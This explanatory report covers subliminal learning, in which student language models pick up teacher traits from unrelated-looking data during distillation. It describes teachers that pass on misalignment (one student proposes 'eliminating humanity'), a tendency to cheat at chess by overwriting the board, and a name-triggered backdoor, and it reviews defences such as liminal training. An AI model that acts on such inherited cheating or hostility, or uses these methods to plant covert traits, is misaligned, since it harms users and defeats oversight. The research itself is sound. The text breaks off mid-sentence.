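# How hidden traits pass between related AI models through distillation, merging and quantization

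## How one base model becomes a family of models

A language model is a program that reads text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program is fairly short, and nearly everything particular to one model is in its weights, the billions of numbers that the program multiplies and adds to compute these probabilities. Very few organisations can afford to produce a good set of weights from scratch, so most developers alter a set that somebody else has published. The new model is then related to the original and to other models made from it, and often becomes the starting point for more.

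Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, now hosts more than 3 million of them. More than 170,000 models build on a single line, Alibaba's Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's autumn survey. In January 2024 only 1% of newly published fine-tunes and other adaptations started from a Qwen model, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), but by February 2026 the figure was 69%. Llama, Meta's line, had its best month in August 2024, at 44%, and later dropped to 11%. These shares include only models whose uploaders named a parent model.

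*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 and describes a family of 147 models over five generations. IBM's original had eighteen direct children, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were copies at lower precision. Only two of the eighteen had children of their own. If a tester finds that one model in the family gives dangerous advice under some odd condition, the number of the other 146 that do the same depends on what each step of descent did to the weights.

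### Weights and where training starts

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the software compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next in some text, then nudges every weight to make that token more likely. Pretraining starts with random weights and repeats this process over an enormous body of general text. A pretrained model from which others are made is called a base model. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations or computer code.

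A model's initialization is the set of weights it has when a given stage of training begins. These weights are random at the start of pretraining, while fine-tuning starts from the finished pretrained weights. In papers about fine-tuned language models, "the same initialization" therefore usually means that two models began from the same pretrained weights, a situation called a shared base in this report. The phrase is easy to misread because in papers on small networks trained from scratch, it refers to the random draw.

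Sharing a design is a much weaker relation than sharing a base. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights, not just its architecture or code. This distinction has a mathematical basis, because networks with the same architecture can produce identical outputs from differently arranged weights. A network computes layers of intermediate values, called hidden units, between its input and output. If a matrix $W_1$ produces one layer's units and $W_2$ takes them as input, reordering the units with a permutation matrix $P$ replaces $W_1$ by $PW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^T$ but leaves the output unchanged. With $n$ units in each of $L$ layers, there are $(n!)^L$ such arrangements. A toy network with two layers of three units already has 36, and real models have thousands of units per layer.

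Which hidden unit takes on which role depends on a model's random initialization, so the five-thousandth weight of one model has no particular relation to the five-thousandth weight of another that was pretrained separately, even if the two behave alike. The weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base do correspond. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that pretraining has already tied each hidden unit to a role. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to undo that.

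### The operations, on an invented family

Take an imaginary base model called Fern, with 7 billion weights, and follow one of those weights through its descendants. In Fern its value is 0.50. (All the values here are made up for easy arithmetic.)

**Fine-tuning.** A hobbyist fine-tunes Fern on conversations in which the assistant names the owl as its favourite animal. The result is Fern-Owl, where our weight has moved to 0.56. In full fine-tuning every weight is free to move. The cheaper and very common alternative is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes each pretrained matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

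$$W = W_0 + c\,BA$$

Here $c$ is a fixed scaling factor, $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can use. Full fine-tuning adjusts $mn$ numbers per matrix, while LoRA adjusts only $mr + rn$ (*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, 2024). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 16.8 million numbers against about 65,500. By default $B$ starts at zero (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026), so a LoRA run begins exactly at the base model. The model's owner can publish the change as a small separate file, called an adapter, or add it permanently to the weights.

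**Distillation.** Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a company has Fern-Owl write solutions to ten thousand arithmetic problems and then trains a fresh copy of Fern on them. The student is Fern-Sums, and our weight in it is 0.52.

This is hard-label distillation: the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. If $y_t$ is the teacher's token at position $t$, $c_t$ is everything before it and $\pi$ is the student's probability, training lowers the quantity

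$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid c_t).$$

This form of distillation requires only text from the teacher. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) attributes its popularity to this, since the best teachers are often closed models and running a teacher throughout training is expensive.

Soft-label distillation uses the teacher's full probabilities $q$ over every possible next token $a$. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss at one position as

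$$-\sum_a q(a \mid c_t)\,\log \pi(a \mid c_t).$$

With hard labels, a student learning to complete "7 + 5 =" is trained only on the answer "12". With soft labels, it is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every token, which might assign 97% to "12", 2% to "twelve", and a tiny share of the remainder to each other token, including "owl". This form of the loss requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a vocabulary that both models share.

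On-policy distillation changes who writes the text. The student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each point along it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives as the standard aim a small reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which at one position is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid c_t)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid c_t)}{q(a \mid c_t)}.$$

This penalises the student for putting probability on tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. A student that has made a mistake in a calculation can then get guidance from that point, which a worked solution by the teacher would not provide. A person who reads the training text sees only the student's own writing, because the teacher contributes only token probabilities.

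None of these variants copies weights from teacher to student. Fern-Sums started with Fern's weights and was trained on Fern-Owl's solutions, but the company could have trained an unrelated base model on the same solutions. A model's full lineage, the record of which models it came from and by which operations, would have to list both connections. Public records mostly list one. The documentation in Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a field for the base model and four kinds of relation to it (fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version), but no relation for a teacher. The page for Fern-Sums would show Fern as its parent, and Fern-Owl would appear only if the uploader chose to mention it.

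**Merging.** Merging combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, with no further training. The usual building block is the task vector, a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of its base: $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$. The merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i,$$

where each $\lambda_i$ sets how much of one model's change to include. With $N$ models and every $\lambda_i$ equal to $1/N$, this is the plain average of their weights. Somebody merges Fern-Owl and Fern-Sums in this way. Our weight has task-vector entries of 0.06 and 0.02, half of each makes 0.04, and the new model, Fern-Mix, has 0.54. Averaging weight by weight presupposes that the same position does the same job in both models, and for models from separate random starts the shuffling of hidden units breaks that assumption.

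**Quantization.** Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which makes Fern a file of about 14 gigabytes. Quantization rounds the weights to a coarse grid so that each takes fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, and the file shrinks to roughly 3.5 gigabytes. In the simplest scheme, with a grid step $s$,

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s),$$

with values beyond the ends of the grid cut off. If $s$ is 0.1, our weight goes from 0.54 to 0.5 in Fern-Mix-4bit, which is also where Fern's own 0.50 would land. For this one weight, rounding has erased everything that happened since pretraining. It can also exaggerate. A weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.54 to 0.56 would round to 0.5 before and 0.6 after, a change five times as large as the real one. Practical formats are finer than this, typically with a separate step size for each small block of weights, but both effects remain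 possible.

Quantization can also come before fine-tuning. QLoRA, which *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reviews, freezes a base model already quantized to 4 bits and trains an adapter beside it, so the update itself is not rounded. A "4-bit fine-tune" may therefore be a model quantized after training, or a quantized base with an unquantized adapter.

| Model | Made by | Weights come from | Trained on outputs of | Example weight |
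|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fern | Pretraining | Random numbers | – | 0.50 |
| Fern-Owl | Fine-tuning on owl conversations | Fern | – | 0.56 |
| Fern-Sums | Hard-label distillation on arithmetic | Fern | Fern-Owl | 0.52 |
| Fern-Mix | Averaging two models | Fern-Owl and Fern-Sums | – | 0.54 |
| Fern-Mix-4bit | Rounding to 4 bits | Fern-Mix | – | 0.5 |

### Trait, capability and mechanism

"Fern-Sums takes after Fern-Owl" could mean several things, and the evidence for them is of different kinds.

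A trait is a measurable tendency in a model's behaviour. For example, a tester asks each model for its favourite animal a hundred times and counts how often it answers "owl". That rate is meaningful only when compared with plain Fern's rate on the same prompts, and different wording may change it. Preferences like this are harmless, but a readiness to blackmail someone in a test scenario is a trait in the same sense.

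A capability is something a model can do with the best prompting, such as multiplying three-digit numbers. The difference between a trait and a capability is clearest in refusals. A model that declines to write malicious software has the trait of refusing, but it may well be able to write it. Later fine-tuning can remove the refusals without teaching the model anything about software.

A model's mechanism is the internal computation that produces its behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) splits a mechanistic explanation into the algorithm (the "what") and the part of the network that carries it out (the "where"). Two models can behave identically but differ in both the algorithm and where it is carried out.

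Their own example is exclusive-or (XOR), a function that takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One network might first compute "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ and $b$", then output 1 if the former holds and the latter does not. Another might compute "$a$ without $b$" and "$b$ without $a$", then output 1 if either holds. The networks agree on all four possible inputs, so no test of their behaviour can tell them apart. But the same internal change can affect them differently. If the first intermediate value in each network is forced to 0, the first network always outputs 0, which is wrong for two of the four inputs, while the second is wrong only when $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0. Similarly, a detector that reads Fern-Owl's internal values for signs of its owl preference may fail on another model, even one that names owls just as often.

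The phrase "the same mechanism" is ambiguous, though. Méloux and colleagues argue that the usual criteria for a good explanation do not single out one algorithm, even for one tiny network. Whether two networks share a mechanism also depends on the level of description. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) distinguishes two procedures by which similar networks add numbers on a clock face, where 8 + 6 makes 2. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, despite their low-level differences, both procedures carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. Both papers can be right because they describe the networks at different levels. Editing particular weights requires the finer description, while the coarser one may be enough to predict what kind of errors a network makes.

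### What "hidden" means

A trait can be hidden in the training data. Fern-Sums learned from ten thousand arithmetic solutions, and neither a human reader nor a software filter would find a mention of owls in any of them. If Fern-Sums still names owls more often than Fern does, that is subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data semantically unrelated to that trait. Researchers mostly study it in teachers and students that share a base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), for example, both come from the small open model Pythia-160M. Whether a trait counts as hidden depends on who or what inspects the data, since a better filter might detect a pattern that a person misses.

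A trait can also go unnoticed in tests of the parent. Suppose Fern gives reckless medical advice, but only late in very long conversations, and its makers tested it only on short ones. The fault is in the weights that all four descendants start from, not hidden in a data set, and their developers have no particular reason to look for it because Fern's test report was clean. By contrast, Fern-Sums's liking for owls can't be seen in the data, but is obvious to anyone who asks the model about animals.

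## What subliminal learning is and what has been shown to pass

Fern-Owl and Fern-Sums are invented, but they are based on a real experiment. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues released *Subliminal Learning* as a preprint in July 2025, and *Nature* published it on 15 April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In their best-known test, a model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model, trained on those lists, began to name the owl as its favourite animal. Other groups have since repeated the procedure many times but disagree about how robust the effect is.

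### The experiment step by step

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely keep to the original recipe:

1. They take an ordinary chat model and give it a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. It begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time" and goes on to tell the model to let this love show in its answers. This is the teacher.
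2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of numbers.
3. They discard every reply that is badly formatted or contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the requests and replies, without the system prompt about cats. This is the student.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

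*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample from a teacher model with a preference for owls. The prompt contained the numbers 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and an instruction to add up to ten more, each with at most three digits, separated by commas and with no other text. The reply began 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. The student model is trained only on prompt-reply pairs like this one.

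When the teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, its weights don't change. Teacher and student start as the same model, and the teacher just has an extra paragraph in its prompt. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that Cloud and colleagues also got the effect from teachers they had fine-tuned to have the trait.

Training on thousands of number lists can change a model in ways unrelated to the teacher's trait, so comparing the student with the original model may mislead. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that long training on numbers made students worse at ordinary language whether or not the teacher had a bias. Experimenters therefore train a control student, a copy of the same model trained in the same way on numbers from a neutral teacher. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder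 him in his sleep'*, a 2026 news report on the *Nature* paper, the student of a GPT-4.1 teacher with a preference for owls chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher. Only the difference, about 48 points, counts as transfer.

### How experimenters measure transfer

The simplest measure is the number of answers that contain the animal's name. Nief and colleagues asked each student 50 differently worded questions and counted these answers among 100 samples per question. But a preference can grow for some time before it changes any answers. Feng and colleagues therefore also give the student the start of an answer, such as "My favorite animal is the", and measure the probability that the animal's name comes next. This probability changes earlier in training than the count does.

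*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also uses such a probability, and subtracts the control student's from it. It also measures the probability of the animal's name after arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where an animal would be a bizarre answer. If the probability of "owl" rose equally there, the student would have become more likely to say the word in general, without preferring the animal. In the small Pythia models, the shift was much stronger on questions about preferences than on these other prompts.

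A student's gain also depends on how strong the trait was in the teacher. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, divide one by the other:

$$\tau = \frac{s_{\text{trait}} - s_{\text{control}}}{t_{\text{trait}} - t_{\text{neutral}}}$$

Here $s$ is how often a student shows the trait and $t$ is how often its teacher does. A ratio of 0 means nothing passed, and 1 means the student gained as much as the teacher had.

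### The original findings

Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, models that give harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions, according to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026). Students became misaligned after training on such a teacher's numbers, code or step-by-step reasoning. Live Science describes a student that, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed to end suffering "by eliminating humanity".

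In their own experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, Askin and colleagues made teachers by fine-tuning the model on bad advice or bad critiques about medicine or sport. An AI judge rated 83.3% of the teachers' answers as misaligned but coherent, compared with 6.7% of the original model's. The rate was 57.6% for students trained on the teachers' harmless-looking answers to everyday requests and 25.6% for students trained on their solutions to maths problems, although the maths group had more than six times as many examples.

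The lower figure is better evidence for subliminal learning, because maths solutions leave less room for subtle flaws that any model could learn from. The everyday requests included requests for advice, and advice can be slightly off even after strict filtering. The comparison with the original model doesn't rule out fine-tuning alone as the cause of the misalignment, but that seems unlikely because the same kinds of training with a well-behaved teacher made misaligned students safe again.

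Subliminal learning has not appeared in every model or for every trait tested. Nief and colleagues report that Cloud's team found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B only when the trait was a preference for cats, penguins, pandas or phoenixes. With other LoRA settings, Nief and colleagues also transferred preferences for eagles, owls and wolves in Qwen, but not for dolphins. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tested 16 animals and found no transfer for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. A preference for peacocks transferred after ten rounds through the data but not after two. Whether a trait transfers therefore depends partly on the training settings.

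Cloud and colleagues also found that numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 teacher with a preference for owls did not give a Qwen student that preference. This result shaped most later work and agreed with their mathematical argument that a student moves towards its teacher when the two share a starting point. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* has since found some transfer between different base models, though it is usually much weaker.

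### Skills and cheating

A one-sentence system prompt can make a model state a preference for owls. Subliminal learning would be less surprising if training on numbers could only nudge a student model towards traits that a short prompt can also produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for traits that no short prompt produces.

Dubiński and colleagues' hardest test uses a small neural network with random weights. It takes four whole numbers between −50 and 50, passes them through two layers of 16 hidden units, and outputs four numbers, which the experimenters round. Its 420 weights define an arbitrary function that could not have appeared in any language model's pretraining data. The teacher, a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model, learned to predict the outputs from 50,000 examples. Predictions are scored by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true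 outputs that they account for. Always guessing the average scores 0, a perfect predictor scores 1, and the teacher scored 0.92.

The teacher then continued 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary instructions, and a filter removed anything containing digits or words from the task. The student trained on this material with soft labels, limited at each position to the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, excluding any the filter would have rejected. Afterwards it predicted the random network's outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.38. Only 3 of the original model's 3,000 answers were in the required format of four whole numbers, while all of the student's were.

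A linear formula fitted to the real examples scores 0.27, so this student had captured some of the network's nonlinear behaviour. But this was the best result from three random networks, and the students of the other two scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formulas. I still count those as transfer, because the students had seen no correct answers, while the formulas were fitted to 50,000 of them.

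A student trained with hard labels scored 0.00, though it still picked up the four-number format.

The original model can already count letters, but poorly. When asked how often a given letter occurs in a list of about a dozen words, it is right 27.3% of the time. Fine-tuning raised the teacher's accuracy to 97.6%. A student trained on the plain text of 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions reached 44.1%, so it gained about a quarter as much as the teacher had. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%.

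Dubiński and colleagues then restricted LoRA, in both teacher and student, to the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. The student's score rose to 59.8%, closing nearly half of the gap between the original model and the new teacher, which scored 95.2%. The untrained original model scored only 29.8% with the best system prompt they could find.

In their chess experiment, the trait is a tendency to cheat. The model plays against a chess engine and can win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board position. The cheating teacher was Qwen3.6-27B with a steering vector, a fixed direction that shifts a model's behaviour, added to its internal activations. It won 90.6% of its games. Students trained on 100,000 of its number lists, again with soft labels, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

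To test whether numbers from any disturbed model could make a student behave worse, Dubiński and colleagues steered other teachers with random vectors of the same strength. None of these control teachers' students cheated in more than 7.3% of games. Each rate comes from only 64 games, but the cheating teacher's three students were fairly consistent, cheating in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50% of games.

All of these results are sensitive to the set-up. Dubiński and colleagues also passed on a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only with a trigger. Students answered in French 23.5% of the time when a prompt contained a female name, and never when it contained a male one. With LoRA on all layers at the same rank, the French rate never exceeded 1%. The researchers do not know why some settings work so much better than others. Training on a teacher's probabilities is common in real distillation, but confining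 LoRA to the attention layers is not, so their results are weak evidence of how often skills pass in practice.

Blank and colleagues argue that a student mostly learns a single steering vector. Dubiński and colleagues optimised such a vector directly on the random-network task, and it scored 0.39, the same as the best student. When they shifted every input by a half, so that none was a whole number, the vector's score fell to 0.11 but the student's fell only to 0.29, so the student had learned something broader than the best vector they found.

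### When a neighbouring trait passes

Most experiments look only for the trait that the teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, also look for its neighbours. They take 30 colours, for example, make a teacher that loves each one, and train a student on each teacher's output. For every student, they then measure how much likelier each of the 30 colours has become as an answer. The results fill a 30 by 30 grid, the trait-transfer matrix, with entries

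$$\mathrm{SL}(z, z') = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p_z(z' \mid q)}{p_0(z' \mid q)}\right].$$

Here $z$ is the teacher's colour, $z'$ is the colour given as an answer, and $q$ is one of ten questions such as "What's your favorite color?" The student of teacher $z$ answers $z'$ with probability $p_z$, and the original model does so with probability $p_0$. An entry of 0.69 means the answer has become about twice as likely. Other experiments measure the diagonal entries, where $z'$ equals $z$.

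A student often gains some other trait more than its teacher's own. For example, a teacher that loved emerald raised "green" more than "emerald" in its student. Zhao and Zhong ran 30 such experiments with colours, animals and cities, using several models and several kinds of training data, which gave 900 students. In 678 of them, some other trait gained more than the teacher's. The teacher's trait gained the most in the other 222, which is still evidence of transfer, because it would have done so in only about 30 if the gains had come in random order.

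Some of these gains do not depend on the particular teacher. Among the 30 colours, the original model answered "blue" 88.5% of the time. Early in training, "blue" became less likely under 29 of the 30 teachers, while most other colours gained. Zhao and Zhong remove these shared shifts by subtracting the average of each row and each column. After this correction, traits in all 30 experiments still gained more from teachers in their own group, such as reds or animals of a similar kind, than from teachers outside it.

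Related traits seem to leave similar marks on the data. For colours, the more similarly two teachers affected the probabilities of numbers, the more training on one teacher's data tended to increase preference for the other's colour, with a correlation of 0.63. For trees, the correlation was only 0.28.

After 50 training steps, the student of a teacher that loved vermilion had gained about equally on red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion, compared with a control student. By the end of training, the gain was 10.89 for red and 0.16 for vermilion. This means "red" had become about 50,000 times as likely, from a very low starting probability, and "vermilion" about 1.2 times as likely. A tester who asked only about vermilion would have found almost no transfer.

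### Hard cases for the definition

The vermilion teacher's student came to prefer red, so strictly speaking it did not acquire its teacher's trait. But it learned this preference from data that mentions no colours, and the neutral teacher's student did not develop it. Calling this subliminal learning seems reasonable as long as the result is reported as a preference for red.

A visible hint in the data is a more serious problem. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answers ordinary instructions, and rules and an AI judge then remove the answers that refer to the country. Feng and colleagues report that the remaining answers still carry subtle traces of the preference, which people and AI judges can often identify by reading the answers. Even a faint readable hint makes the data related to the trait. Such cases belong to covert influence,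 the wider class in which training data shifts a trait while showing little or no sign of it.

The letter-counting students also trained on ordinary answers, and a filter for words about letters and spelling could have missed hints about the skill. Training a student from a different base model can check for this, because any capable model should be able to learn from hints in the meaning of the text. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which is from another family, on the Qwen teacher's answers. It scored 9.5% at letter counting, against 9.3% for its control. Direct training on the task brought the same model to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill but evidently did not learn it from the teacher's answers.

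A student may merely mention cats more often. Feng and colleagues measure this by asking for a short story or a description of a perfect weekend and counting the answers that mention the animal. Whether this counts as the teacher's trait depends on what that trait was. The usual system prompt tells the teacher to work its love of the animal into its answers, so a student that puts cats into its stories is behaving like its teacher. If "cat" has also become a more likely answer to a sum, that looks more like a general bias towards the word.

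One-word questions can miss a trait that a student has picked up. Feng and colleagues asked students to name their favourite animal in one word. Many answered "Qwen", the name of the model, but brought up the teacher's animal in everyday answers. The researchers recommend measuring both kinds of answer.

The system prompt used in the test also affects the result. Nief and colleagues trained one student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with Qwen's default system prompt, which states the model's name and maker. The student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test included that prompt and in 12.9% when it didn't, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

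## Why a shared starting point pulls a student toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain how number lists can pass on a preference. If a student and its teacher started from the same weights, one small training step in which the student imitates the teacher, on any input, cannot move the student's weights against the direction in which the teacher's weights moved. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem for squared error, which is the version given here.

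### One imitation step

Write the shared starting weights as one long list of numbers, $\theta_0$. Training moved the teacher to $\theta_0 + D_T$, so $D_T$ is the teacher's task vector. The student is still at $\theta_0$. Give both models an input $x$, and let $f(x;\theta)$ be the outputs of a network with weights $\theta$. The matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of these outputs at $\theta_0$, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. If the teacher has not moved far, then

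$$f(x;\theta_0 + D_T) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + J D_T,$$

so the two models' outputs differ by $J D_T$. The student trains to reduce half the square of this difference. The gradient of that loss at $\theta_0$ is $-J^T J D_T$, and gradient descent moves against the gradient. A step of size $a$ therefore changes the student's weights by

$$D_S = a\,J^T J D_T.$$

To compare the two movements, take their inner product:

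$$D_S \cdot D_T = a\,|J D_T|^2.$$

A squared length is never negative. This one is zero only when $J D_T = 0$, which means that the teacher's training did not change its outputs on this input, so the student has nothing to imitate. A batch of inputs gives an average of such squares, which can't be negative either. The argument doesn't depend on what $x$ means, so swapping digits for noise, or animals for numbers, changes the size of the square but can't make it negative.

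The result assumes that the teacher's parameters changed little enough for the straight-line approximation to hold. It also assumes that the student takes only one step, because after that it is no longer where the teacher began. Finally, it assumes that both models start from the same parameters, since otherwise their outputs would also differ for reasons unrelated to the teacher's training.

A student that moves in the teacher's direction does not necessarily acquire its trait. The link is simplest if the teacher's own training was also one small step, down the gradient of a loss that measures the trait. Then $D_T$ points in a direction that lowers this loss, and to a first approximation, so does any student step that has a positive inner product with $D_T$. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that real teachers train for many steps, so this is a considerable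 idealisation.

### An example with two weights

In a model with two weights, $w = (w_1, w_2)$, and a single output $w \cdot x$, the derivative $J$ is the input, and the straight-line approximation is exact. The teacher and student both start at $(0,0)$, and training moves the teacher to $(1,0)$. On the input $(1,2)$, the teacher outputs 1 and the student outputs 0. With a step size of 0.1, the student moves by $0.1 \times 1 \times (1,2) = (0.1, 0.2)$. The inner product of this move with the teacher's displacement is $+0.1$.

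Suppose the trait is a high output on a different input, $(1,0)$, where the teacher gives 1. The student's output there has risen from 0 to 0.1 without training on that input. The step has also raised its output on $(0,1)$ to 0.2, although the teacher's is 0. If the student repeats the step many times on $(1,2)$, its weights settle at $(0.2, 0.4)$. Its output on $(1,2)$ then matches the teacher's, so it stops learning with only a fifth of the trait.

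The step must also be small. A step size of 0.5 would take the student to $(0.5, 1)$, which is farther from the teacher than where it began, even though the inner product would still be positive.

Now change only the student's start:

| Student's start | Student's output on (1,2) | Teacher's output on (1,2) | Student's step | Inner product with teacher's displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | (0.1, 0.2) | +0.1 |
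| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | (−0.2, −0.4) | −0.2 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 | (0.2, 0.4) | +0.2 |

The student that starts at $(3,0)$ gets closer to the teacher's final weights, but by lowering the weight that the teacher's training raised. The student that starts at $(-1,0)$ also has a different start from the teacher, and happens to move the same way as the teacher. A student with a different start can therefore move in the same direction as its teacher, but is not guaranteed to. The weights of deep networks with separate random starts do not correspond, so being close to the teacher's weights would not mean much.

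### A digit classifier that trains on noise

The theorem covers the first training step, but real training takes hundreds or thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the pull lasts. Their small network, taken from Cloud and colleagues' original work, reads a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit and passes it through two hidden layers of 256 units. It has ten class outputs, one for each digit, and three auxiliary outputs with no meaning.

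The teacher trains on 50,000 labelled digits, with a loss that involves only the class outputs. Its auxiliary outputs also shift, because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and trains to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. Its training uses no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's class outputs.

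Over 100 runs, the students classified an average of 55.3% of test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

During training, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the imitation loss, which the student followed, with the gradient of its classification error on held-out digits, both taken at the student's current weights. The two had a positive inner product on 78% of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The average step was therefore almost entirely irrelevant to recognising digits, but over about 300 steps this slight alignment was evidently enough to improve the student's digit recognition.

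To check that the lean was the cause, the researchers removed it. Whenever the two gradients agreed, they subtracted from the student's step the part that pointed along the digit gradient:

$$\tilde g_{\text{imitate}} = g_{\text{imitate}} - \frac{g_{\text{imitate}} \cdot g_{\text{digit}}}{|g_{\text{digit}}|^2}\, g_{\text{digit}}.$$

Accuracy fell to chance level (10.1%), while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. That makes sense, because the cosine is so small that the subtraction removes almost nothing needed to match them.

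This is good evidence that the alignment matters, though some of the drop may come from a slight imbalance in the test. The researchers left a step unchanged when it pointed against digit learning, so they removed only the part of the signal that helped the student learn digits. As a defence, the method is limited because it requires a way to measure the unwanted trait in advance.

### Liminal training

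A defence that needs no knowledge of the trait would be more useful. The 2025 workshop paper *Liminal Training* proposed one after finding that small Qwen models acquired a trait in a sharp spike during the first 10 to 20 steps of fine-tuning. The idea is to hold the student close to the original model during this early period and then let go. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}},$$

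where the second term grows as the student's output probabilities depart from those of the original model. The weight $\lambda(t)$ stays at its full value for the first pass through the data and then falls steadily to zero.

The penalty hardly helped in the digit classifier. Kitkana and Arora applied it to the auxiliary outputs, and the students still reached 49.0% accuracy. Digit learning slowed at first, then sped up again as the penalty faded.

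Results were much better in language models. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning on a biased teacher's number lists, the probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points. With liminal training it rose by 0.2. When the data were worked solutions to maths problems, the probability rose by 3.3 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.85 with liminal training, and the liminally trained students improved almost as much at maths (22.2 points against 23.0).

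These figures are averages over the whole of training, so a penalty that only delayed the trait would also lower them. Delay alone probably doesn't explain the result for the number lists, because the trait barely appeared at any stage. It is harder to rule out for Gemma-3-4B, the worst case on maths solutions, where the average rise fell from 13.3 points to 4.1.

A penalty applied early in training can work much better than one applied late. In another experiment, Yanagisawa and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on maths solutions written in French and then asked it questions in English. Averaged over training, it answered in French 75% of the time without a penalty, 39% with a penalty only in the last third of training, and 5.5% with liminal training, the same rate as the original model. The French is plainly visible in the data, so this isn't subliminal learning.

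Yanagisawa and colleagues do not know why liminal training works in language models, so its failure on digits is hard to interpret. It may matter that the digit student trains on the teacher's exact auxiliary probabilities, while the language models trained only on sampled text. Exact probabilities keep pulling the student toward the teacher until its own probabilities match them perfectly.

### How matching one output changes another

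Li and colleagues study outputs rather than weights, asking how one training step on a noise image changes the student's class scores for a real digit. They use a kernel, a function that measures how strongly training on one input changes a network's output for another.

In their network, the hidden layers produce a list of values, and two separate matrices turn these into outputs. The class head $W_z$ gives the digit scores and the auxiliary head $W_h$ gives the meaningless outputs. The kernel $K$ measures how far a weight change that alters the hidden values on the noise image also alters them on the digit. Let $r$ be the correction that the teacher's training made to its class scores for this digit, raising the right answer and lowering the others. With one teacher step, one student step and a shared start, the change in the student's class scores is

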